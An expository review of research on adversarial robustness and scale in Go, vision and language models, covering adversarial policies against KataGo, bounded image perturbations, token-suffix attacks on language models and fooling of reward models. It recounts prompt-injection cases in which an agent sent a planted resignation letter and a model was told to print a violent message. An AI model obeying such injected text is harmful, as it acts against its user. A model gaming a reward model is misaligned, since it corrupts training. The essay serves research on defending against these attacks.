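# Why larger and more capable networks remain exploitable: shared and domain-specific explanations in Go, vision and language

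## Background: robustness, scale and the rival explanations

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning system performs on the worst inputs or opponents an attacker can find. Neural networks are usually much less robust than their performance under ordinary conditions would suggest. Researchers have studied this gap closely in the board game Go, image recognition and language models.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a Go program that loses to amateurs but beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in over 97% of games (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The standard example in vision comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which an image classifier labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change to the pixels too small to notice. In language, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against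 prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which a user asked a web-browsing agent for an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead.

These systems were all capable, so it is puzzling that they could be exploited. If better average performance produced worst-case robustness by itself, developers could simply keep scaling. KataGo lost to attackers even though Go seemed to be a domain where capability should bring robustness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that Go programs were already far above human level, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the game is inherently adversarial.

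Vision and language models show the same gap between average and worst-case performance. One of the stronger entries in *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of image classifiers built to resist attack, labels 78.8% of ordinary pictures correctly and 62.1% of attacked ones. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition to attack 13 leading language models. Attackers succeeded against all of them, and capability correlated only weakly with robustness. Worst-case performance has improved, but more slowly than average performance.

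### What "robust" and "scale" mean

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may know and do. In the Go work, the attacker has "gray-box" access to the victim, the fixed system it targets. The attacker can run the victim's network on any position but cannot read the network's weights.

Researchers have a standard measure of robustness for images, described below. Because Go had no such measure, Tseng and colleagues proposed three, which they think also suit more general agents.

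- Human robustness. Suppose an all-knowing observer could pause the system at any point and hand the decision to a person of ordinary skill. If that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result, the system is not human-robust.
- Training-compute robustness. This is the least computation an attacker needs to train an adversary that beats the system at least a fraction 1 − *p* of the time, using no more computation per move than the victim. Nobody can search every way of training an adversary, so experiments only give upper bounds. At *p* = 50% there is a trivial one, the cost of training the victim itself, since a copy of the victim wins half its games.
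- Inference-compute robustness. This is how quickly the system's win rate against an adversary climbs as the system gets more computation per move.

The first yardstick is the harshest on KataGo: an amateur can avoid the known blunders virtually every time.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong without changing the right answer. An adversarial policy is the equivalent for games, a way of playing trained to beat one particular opponent by making it blunder. Wang and colleagues looked for circular results to distinguish such a policy from a stronger player. Their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and most amateurs beat the adversary.

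Developers often respond with adversarial training, meaning training that includes attacks or situations taken from them. How well a defence appears to work depends heavily on how it is tested. Testers can use fixed attacks, which existed before the defence, or adaptive attacks, which are developed against the defended system. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) recounts how adaptive attackers in 2025 raised success rates against twelve popular language-model defences from nearly 0% to over 90%. Resisting fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

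Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the failure the attacker wants. Dziemian and colleagues measure it per attempt and report rates from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. Kurakin and colleagues instead run a long search in each test scenario and count the scenarios in which it succeeds, so the two sets of results are not comparable. A low rate per attempt is less reassuring when the attacker can try again, since even a 0.5% rate means one success in every 200 attempts on average.

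An attack transfers when it is made for one system but also works on another. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) observed this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the first report of hardly perceptible image perturbations. The same perturbation could fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. Transfer is good evidence that systems share a weakness, but only if they take the same kind of input. An image perturbation cannot be applied to a Go position, so showing a cause common to Go, vision and language requires other evidence.

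"Scale" is at least as slippery as "robust". It covers four quantities.

- Parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The tables in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) include attack-resistant classifiers of 22.8 million and of 104.1 million parameters.
- Training data. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared vision models trained on anything from 1.2 million to 22 billion images.
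- Training compute, the total computation spent on learning. Tseng and colleagues put KataGo's at about 21,700 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor) by June 2022 and about 41,500 by May 2024.
- Run-time compute, what the finished system spends on each answer. In Go this is search. In language models it is mostly reasoning before the answer: *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tests one model, GPT-6-Astra, at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

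These often rise together, which makes it hard to credit an improvement to any one of them, but one can rise without another. KataGo's strongest network at the end of 2023 needed about as much compute per position as the one Wang and colleagues had attacked, but had been trained with roughly 1.5 times as much compute. "Scale does not fix robustness" is four separate claims, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

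### Enough Go to follow the attacks

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines, not diagonally, form a connected group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When a group loses its last liberty, the opponent captures it and removes it from the board. No move may recreate an earlier position. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins, counting both their stones and the empty points they surround.

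Much of the skill lies in judging which groups will survive. An eye is an empty point, or a small pocket of them, that a group encloses. A group with a single eye can die, because the opponent can fill the outside liberties and then play into the eye to take the last liberty. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once, and a stone played into either one alone would have no liberties.

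A cyclic group is a connected set of stones that loops back on itself around other stones. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project page for the attacks, describes how the original attack exploits these groups. The adversary forms a small group, lets the victim surround it, and then surrounds the victim's ring. A human in the victim's position would capture the small group, which would open up space for the ring to survive. KataGo, the victim, has many chances to do this but keeps predicting a win with high confidence until the ring can no longer be saved.

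KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a tree search working together. The network has two outputs: a policy, which gives each possible next move a probability, and a value, which estimates who will win from the current position. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. At a position *x* where it is KataGo's turn, the search steps to the move *c* with the highest score on

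V(*c*) + α · P(*c*) · √(S(*x*) − 1) / (1 + S(*c*))

Here V(*c*) is the average value estimate over the positions already examined after *c*, P(*c*) is the policy's probability for *c*, S is the number of positions examined from a given point onwards, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second favours moves that have a high policy probability but have been searched little. At the opponent's turns, the search instead chooses the move that looks worst for KataGo. When the search budget runs out, the program picks a move based on how many positions the search examined after each one.

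The search budget is measured in visits, the number of positions examined before a move. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo with up to ten million, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The search gets both V and P from the network. If the network evaluates a class of positions incorrectly, the search can correct the error only by reaching later positions that the network evaluates correctly.

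KataGo's network learns by self-play, from games the program plays against itself. Training adjusts the policy to match the search's choices and the value to predict the winner. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from. This process needs no human teacher, but it means KataGo trains almost entirely against an opponent that plays the way it does.

### Attacks on pictures and on text

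A digital picture is a grid of numbers. A bounded perturbation changes each number by at most a small amount, ε. A common choice is ε = 4/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 4 on a scale of 255. In the notation of *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the attacker starts with a picture *x* and looks for a picture *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖∞ ≤ ε that the model gets wrong. The bound is meant to ensure that the correct answer stays the same, since a picture of a panda still shows a panda after its pixels change slightly.

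Finding such a picture can be very cheap. The method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* takes a single step:

*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, *x*, *y*))

J is the model's error on picture *x* with correct label *y*, and θ are the model's parameters. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the error. The attacker changes each value by ε in that direction. Stronger attacks repeat this process with smaller steps.

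Language models have a different problem, called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes for a user, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows the attacker's wishes instead of the user's. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. David C attributes the problem to the fact that a language model receives commands and data as one stream of tokens, or fragments of text, and predicts the next one, whereas a well-built database query keeps commands and data separate.

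Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and wants the model to ignore its own safeguards. Prompt injection also has no bound ε on the size of the change, so the attacker can write almost anything that fits in the email.

### The candidate explanations

The oldest explanation that people still cite is linearity. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that networks respond too linearly to their inputs, so thousands of tiny, well-chosen changes to an input add up to a large change in the output. Researchers have since turned to other accounts, but Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there is still no consensus on the basic mechanism.

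In one family of explanations, networks are exploitable because they rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the right answer on ordinary data but stop doing so under a small or deliberate change. Training rewards a network for using anything predictive, so it learns these patterns along with more robust ones. An attacker can then make the non-robust patterns point to a wrong answer without altering what a human would see.

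Another explanation is that features interfere with each other inside the network. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which researchers call superposition. Changing many features at once can then activate another that should have stayed inactive. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) cautiously suggested a link to adversarial examples, noting that there were compelling theories that didn't involve superposition. Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause.

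The sparse coverage explanation is that training almost never visits the situations an attacker can bring about. Nothing then corrects the network's errors in those situations, and they barely affect its average score. Tseng and colleagues suspect something like this in Go, where playing only against an equal that reasons the same way may discourage exploration.

Finally, the architecture may cause the vulnerability. Every architecture has an inductive bias, a tendency to learn some kinds of solution before others. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer proposed that the network had learned a local rule for judging whether a group is alive, and that this rule fails on large groups. The missing boundary between instructions and data in language models is a different architectural explanation.

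### Common causes and domain-specific ones

A common-cause explanation attributes failures in several domains to one mechanism, while a domain-specific explanation attributes each domain's failures to something peculiar to that domain or its architectures. The missing boundary between instructions and data is a domain-specific explanation as it stands, because KataGo takes no instructions. Superposition is a candidate for a common cause, because any network might have more features to represent than dimensions to put them in.

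Go programs, classifiers and language models may all have seen too few attacks in training and still fail for different reasons, so that shared description doesn't establish a common cause. A common-cause explanation has to name a mechanism that someone can change, and predict that changing it helps in every domain where it is supposed to operate. A domain-specific explanation predicts that removing a feature peculiar to one domain should eliminate the failure there, and gives no reason to expect any effect elsewhere.

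Causes can also combine. Crowding might make some features fragile, and poor coverage might be why training never repairs them. In that case there would be no single cause to identify, but it would still make sense to ask how much each contributes and whether fixing one would be enough.

The choice of explanation matters because people draw general lessons from Go. Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is out of reach in a game this narrow and well defined, it will probably be harder still in open-ended applications. Wang and colleagues allowed that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Whatever caused them, KataGo's losses show that superhuman average play does not guarantee robustness. But predicting that another agent will have similar weaknesses requires some idea of the cause. We may learn a lot from the losses about an agent that reads email if they result from something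 ordinary training does to any network, but little if they result from a quirk of convolutional networks on a Go board.

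## What more scale has done for robustness in Go, vision and language

Any explanation of these failures has to fit the results of scaling systems up. Those results differ by domain and by whether researchers increased parameters, training data, training compute or run-time compute.

### Training an attacker against KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary with most of KataGo's self-play method but changed the opponent, which they call victim-play. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. If it also learned from KataGo's moves, it would learn to imitate KataGo, whereas the aim is to find positions that KataGo handles badly.

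The tree search also had to change. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict its opponent's replies because the opponent is a copy of itself, but the adversary plays against a different network. The modified search picks the adversary's moves much as KataGo's search would, but it samples KataGo's moves from the probabilities given by KataGo's policy network. The attacker needs gray-box access to get those probabilities.

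The standard version of this search assumes that KataGo plays straight from its policy network without searching. This assumption saves compute but is wrong whenever KataGo does search. A second version runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree, which predicts its moves properly but multiplies the compute needed by KataGo's search budget. The main results use the standard version.

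The adversary's network started from random weights. The threat model ruled out copying KataGo's weights, and starting fresh also made training more likely to find weaknesses instead of producing a slightly stronger Go player. But a random network loses almost every game to a strong opponent, so it gets little signal about what works. KataGo's training method helped because it also makes the network predict details such as who will own each point on the board, which the adversary could learn even from lost games. Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum in which the adversary first faced an early, weak version of KataGo, moved on to later versions as it started winning, and finally faced KataGo with increasing amounts of search.

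### The pass attack and the cyclic attack

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner and left stray stones in the areas that KataGo dominated. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passed, and the adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules that KataGo trained with, KataGo got no points for empty territory that still had the adversary's stones in it, so the adversary won the count.

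Human players would normally agree that the stray stones were dead and remove them before counting, so this attack is weak evidence of a gap in KataGo's understanding of Go. The attack also weakens when KataGo uses search. Against KataGo with just eight visits, the adversary won 15% of games using the search method that needs less compute and 88% using the one that needs more. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a hand-written rule against passing while the outcome could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against that version.

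The researchers repeated the whole procedure against the patched KataGo and got the cyclic attack, in which KataGo builds a ring of stones and fails to detect that the ring is in danger of capture. This attack is much harder to dismiss than the pass attack. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It also won all 1,000 games against the unpatched version, so the patch had not created the weakness. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, which the researchers estimated at about 14% of KataGo's training compute and which was over a hundred times the compute used for the pass attack.

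The adversary loses to amateurs, so it has not simply found a more efficient way to become good at Go. Wang and colleagues put it on a public Go server for a month, and novices could beat it there too.

The attack is also simple enough for a person to learn. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, extra stones placed on the board at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat practically any human or machine.

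Other Go programs share the weakness. Without any retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. These rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's. Humans, who can adjust to their opponent, have used the cyclic strategy to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai.

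### What search and further training did for KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic adversary against the unpatched KataGo with different amounts of run-time compute.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search makes it harder to exploit and helps it judge the decisive positions more accurately. But between 4,096 and ten million visits, the adversary's win rate fell by only seven or eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in search. If that pace continued, KataGo would need around ten billion visits per move just to win half its games against the adversary. Ten million visits already take over an hour, so each move would take more than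 a month. This extrapolation is crude, because the win rates at the two highest search levels each come from only 50 games, but search doesn't look like a practical defence.

The adversary did all this with 600 visits per move. More visits did not help and may have hurt, so its success does not seem to come from looking further ahead than KataGo. Wang and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Timbers and colleagues, who attacked a private copy of AlphaZero, an earlier self-taught game program. Their attack won 90% of games when the victim did not search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Search therefore reduced the problem without removing it in AlphaZero as well as in KataGo.

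KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training run, so the effect of more training can be studied separately from that of more search. The attack that beat the newest network also worked well on a network from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a much earlier one. An attack that beat the much earlier network did not transfer well to either of the later ones. Self-play therefore seems to repair some weaknesses, but it left KataGo with a different one that persisted through roughly three quarters of the training run. Later versions that trained on cyclic positions still lost many games to a retrained adversary.

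These experiments say little about parameters. Wang and colleagues did not vary the size of KataGo's network while holding its training fixed.

### How far above humans is KataGo?

The Go results are surprising only if KataGo really is much better than people. One check is a July 2026 match in which Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first of three games against KataGo and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*).

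Shin received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth a lead of about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin also had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that most observers still expected Shin to lose, because KataGo had beaten other professionals overwhelmingly at the same handicap.

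Shin won by playing well, avoiding fights and protecting the early lead, so these wins measure KataGo's ordinary strength. They suggest that under tight time limits KataGo is about two stones better than the best human, a large but not unbridgeable gap. Shin, the world's best player, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo, whereas Pelrine, using the cyclic attack, could give KataGo nine stones and still win. The comparison is loose because the two faced different versions of KataGo under different conditions, but those differences seem unlikely to account for a swing of eleven stones.

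### A scaling law for attacked pictures

KataGo's self-play originally included no opponent trying to exploit it. Vision researchers have tried the more direct approach of scaling up adversarial training.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this approach can go on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. It is a toy problem, and the best classifiers get nearly 100% of the ordinary pictures right. The attacker's bound ε is 8/255.

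Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 of L(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

Here *f*_θ is the classifier, *x* is a picture with correct label *y*, and L is the classifier's error. The inner part finds the allowed change δ that makes the error largest. The outer part adjusts θ to reduce the average error on pictures changed in this way. Nobody can compute the worst δ exactly, so the usual method approximates it with ten small gradient steps. Each training step then takes about nine times as much computation as normal.

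Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters. For training data they used between 5 million and 100 million artificial pictures, from generators that varied in realism. They then fitted a formula to the results:

L(*N*, *D*) = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the training set grows. *E* is the error that remains however large both become. More realistic training pictures reduce *E*, but the formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90% even with unlimited, perfectly realistic pictures.

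The formula also showed that earlier record holders had used their compute inefficiently, because their networks were too large and had seen too few pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute as a previous record holder with 267 million parameters to train a network with 79 million parameters on more data. It scored 71.59% under attack, about one percentage point higher than the larger network. With more compute they reached 73.71%, a record in 2024. Scale therefore improved robustness, but the balance between parameters and data also mattered.

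Reaching human-level robustness by scaling up looks hopeless. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors, which is hundreds of millions of times what their best model used. An extrapolation over that range could easily be wrong by a large factor, but even a thousandth of that computation would be unreasonable for recognising tiny pictures of things like cats and ships.

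### When people fail too

Part of the gap between models and perfect accuracy comes from the benchmark itself. The best model got 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test pictures wrong. Three members of the research team tried to classify those 2,629 and also made many mistakes. If they had got the other 7,371 right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, which is close to where the scaling law levels off.

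This is because some attacks change what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of these, the model and most of the humans gave the same wrong answer, and many of the pictures clearly show a different kind of object from the one in the label. A classifier that calls such a picture a dog when the benchmark's label is "horse" is not making a mistake in any useful sense.

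If the ceiling near 90% comes from bad labels, there is no need for a theory of why networks can't pass it. But the human study is weak evidence. It had only three participants, all from the team, and the assumption about the other 7,371 pictures inflates their score. The attack also targeted the network rather than human eyesight, so 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack aimed at them. The close match with the scaling law could be partly luck.

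Invalid pictures also explain only a minority of the model's errors. Without them, the best model scores 79.49%, while the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. After adversarial training with up to 500 million pictures, the model still trails people by 17 points on pictures that people can recognise.

### Larger classifiers and attacks that nobody optimised

Zimmerli and colleagues report a more favourable result for scale. They tested 36 existing vision models on altered photographs. The alterations were random colour changes, two kinds of geometric mask, pasted-in objects, common corruptions such as noise, and artistic renditions of the same objects.

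Looking at one quantity at a time, a model with ten times the training data had an attack success rate about 3.2 percentage points lower, and a model with ten times the parameters had one about 13.4 points lower. But larger models usually get more data, so these two figures partly measure the same thing. A joint fit separates them:

attack success rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(pictures) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters)

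In this fit, increasing parameters tenfold lowers the success rate by about 12.5 points, while increasing data tenfold lowers it by less than half a point, so almost all of the apparent benefit of more data came from model size.

I would not lean too hard on the exact numbers, one might say, but the models themselves point the same way. 

DINOv2-G, which has 1.1 billion parameters and trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. Two SigLIP models of roughly similar size nearly matched it, but they trained on about 155 times as many images. The 36 models also differ in architecture and training method, so a fit across them cannot show how changing only a model's size would affect its robustness.

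The bigger limitation is that Zimmerli and colleagues did not search for the mask or noise that would fool a particular model. They applied the same kinds of alteration to every model, which measures how well models cope with unusual pictures but is far from a worst-case test. They leave gradient-based attacks to future work, but cite a 2023 study by Singh and colleagues in which larger models generally did better against optimised perturbations of ordinary-sized photographs. The benefit of size is therefore probably not confined to easy attacks.

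Even on these attacks, people did better than the models. Six participants averaged over 93% accuracy at every strength of one geometric mask. At the strongest setting, the best models misidentified about 13% of the pictures that people could identify.

### Language models of different sizes

The effect of size is easier to isolate in language models, because developers release families of models that differ mainly in their number of parameters. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used two such families, with Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

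Most of the tasks involved classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive or which of two words is longer. Classification is less interesting than open conversation, but it leaves no doubt about whether an attack has worked. Howe and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was right before it and wrong after it, so that a weak model's ordinary mistakes would not be counted as poor robustness.

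All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the text. The simplest tries random strings until one works. The second, called GCG, starts with an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the model's gradients to find promising swaps. The third, BEAST, builds its string one token at a time, keeps the seven most damaging candidates at each step and does not need gradients.

Without adversarial training, the effect of size was inconsistent. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, increasing Pythia from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made it easier to attack. On comparing word lengths, size made no apparent difference. Qwen2.5 showed some benefit from size on two tasks and no clear benefit on two others.

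Howe and colleagues also tested whether the chat versions of Qwen2.5 would answer harmful requests under attack. The larger models were consistently more robust. All of these versions had already gone through safety training, and the team suspects that the larger ones benefited more from it.

Their adversarial training experiments support that idea. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples.

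On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they still needed more compute because they use more to process each example.

Larger models also generalised better to some changes in the attack. After training against strings at the end of the text, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness when the string was placed 90% of the way through, while small models improved slowly or stalled. Training did not reliably protect models of any size when the attacker made the small change of putting the string at the very beginning.

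### Does the attacker or the defender gain more from compute?

Howe and colleagues then asked what happens when both sides spend more. They fixed the attack success rate at 2% and measured how much compute the attacker needed to reach it as the defender did more adversarial training. On logarithmic axes the results lie near a straight line, which means that

attacker's compute ∝ (defender's compute)^*s*

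If *s* were 1, the attacker would have to double their compute each time the defender doubled theirs. In the study, *s* was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker has the advantage when model size is fixed. If *s* were 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only about 41% more compute to keep up when the defender doubled theirs.

As models grow, the balance shifts towards the defender, and attacks take more effort at every level of defence. If this continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more effort than defending it. This is the most hopeful result for scale in any of the three domains, but it relies on extending a trend beyond the models in the study. It also assumes that the attacker uses the kind of attack the defender trained against, and the failure against strings at the beginning of the text shows how much this assumption can matter.

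Scale can also give attackers new options. Howe and colleagues cite Anil and colleagues (2024), who filled a model's context with examples of bad behaviour for it to copy. This often worked better on larger models that could take in more text, presumably because larger models are good at learning from examples.

### Reward models: the middle size did best

A reward model is a language model that scores answers, and developers use its scores to train other models. If the reward model is easy to fool, the model being trained can learn to get high scores with bad answers. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong reward model that, as far as they know, had no adversarial training.

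In three of the attacks, a program edits a bad answer for up to 512 steps to try to make it outscore a good one. The edits are simple character and word changes, token swaps chosen with the model's gradients, or word swaps that a second language model rates as plausible. In the fourth attack, the program inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score rises at all.

| Parameters | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence |
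|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

The mid-sized model, with 3 billion parameters, was the hardest to fool with edits, and the largest was about as easy to fool this way as the smallest. Inserted sentences rarely fooled any of the models, but they worked more often as size increased. There is only one model of each size, and the largest started from a different release of the underlying language model than the other two, so the mid-sized model's greater resistance to edits may have little to do with its size. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that larger models are reliably more robust.

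Tamber and colleagues also show that a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. They trained a retriever, a model that finds relevant passages for a search query, to resist simple edits. A small search for damaging edits succeeded 9.3% of the time, while a larger search with the same kinds of edit succeeded 78.0% of the time. Using only a weak attack could distort a comparison of model sizes in the same way.

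### Letting language models reason for longer

Run-time compute is the form of scale that developers can increase without retraining a model. Howe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues which suggests that giving language models more run-time compute can reliably improve their robustness. This is plausible because a model that reasons before answering has a chance to notice that an instruction in an email did not come from its user.

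KataGo's record is a reason for some caution about how far reasoning can protect language models. Search is also a way of thinking before acting, and more of it steadily helped KataGo, but no practical amount made it safe. Like KataGo's search, a language model's reasoning relies on the network that the attacker is trying to fool, so the network's misjudgements may carry over into the reasoning. The analogy is imperfect because a language model can reason explicitly about whether someone is attacking it, and KataGo cannot.

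Tamber and colleagues give one small example with a reasoning model. They inserted an instruction at the start of a medical passage, telling the model to print a violent message, and then asked GPT-5.1, at high reasoning effort, to rate how relevant the passage was to a query. The model gave the passage the top rating, though Tamber and colleagues think a lower rating or a refusal would have been better. It did not print the message, so this is a mild failure and arguably a partial success.

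### Why size may be necessary without being enough

There is a theoretical reason to expect that robust networks have to be large. Bubeck and Sellke proved it in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Their result concerns how steep a fitted function has to be. A function *f* has Lipschitz constant *L* if its output never changes by more than *L* times the change in its input:

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| ≤ *L* · ‖*x* − *x′*‖

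A small *L* means that small perturbations can only have small effects. Suppose a network with *p* parameters fits *n* training examples, each consisting of *d* numbers. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Bubeck and Sellke showed that

*L* ≥ √(*nd* / *p*)

Roughly *n* parameters can be enough to fit *n* examples of *d* numbers each, but fitting them smoothly takes roughly *nd*. For a million examples of a thousand numbers each, that is about a billion parameters. A network with only ten million would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10, so its output must change steeply somewhere.

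The theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the network fits them more closely than the noise would justify, and that the inputs are spread out in a particular way. More importantly, it implies that a network with too few parameters cannot be smooth, but does not guarantee that one with enough parameters will be. Ordinary training rewards correct answers on the training data, which a large network can give without being smooth.

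The bound does fit one of the vision results. For images of a fixed size, it implies that parameters should grow in proportion to the number of examples, and Bartoldson and colleagues found that the most efficient adversarial training increases both at about the same rate. This is weak support, because non-adversarial training of language models follows much the same rule. The bound is also about small changes to numerical inputs, so it doesn't directly apply to an opponent who makes legal moves in Go or an attacker who can write a whole paragraph into an email.

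More scale has often improved robustness in Go, vision and language, but the gains depend on the kind of scale, the task and the attack, and so far they have not stopped networks from being exploitable.

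## Predictive features that break under attack

One explanation for why larger networks remain exploitable is that ordinary training gives them no reason to avoid patterns that an attacker can easily reverse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that real pictures are full of such patterns. On this account, a classifier fooled by an attack may still have learned its task well, because the patterns it relied on help to classify real pictures.

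### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define features for a problem with two classes, where the correct label *y* is +1 or −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

- A feature is useful if E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, which means that it tends to agree with the label.
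- A useful feature is robustly useful if E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where δ is any change the attacker may make. It still tends to agree with the label after the worst allowed change to every picture.
- A useful feature is non-robust if it fails that second condition for every γ ≥ 0. The attacker can make it point away from the correct label on average.

In this model, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total. Ordinary training chooses the weights that best match the labels, so a feature matters only for how well it predicts them. Adversarial training measures the error after the worst allowed change to the input, so relying on a non-robust feature increases the error.

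### A worked example

Suppose each picture consists of two numbers, a strong signal and a faint one. The strong signal equals the label 90% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The faint signal is a tenth as large but matches the label's sign 99% of the time. The two signals make their mistakes independently, and the attacker can change each number by up to 0.2.

Rescaling the faint signal to a variance of 1 multiplies it by ten, so the attacker's 0.2 becomes 2.

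| | Strong signal | Faint signal |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 |
| Usefulness after the worst change | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.98 − 2 = −1.02 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that follows its sign | 90% | 99% |
| The same classifier's accuracy under attack | 90% | 0% |

Combining the signals doesn't help. When they disagree, the faint one is right eleven times as often as the strong one, so the most accurate classifier always follows the faint signal. It gets 99% of ordinary pictures right and every attacked picture wrong. A classifier that follows the strong signal gets 90% of both ordinary and attacked pictures right, but training for accuracy on ordinary pictures would never produce it.

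### Why a better learner may be no safer

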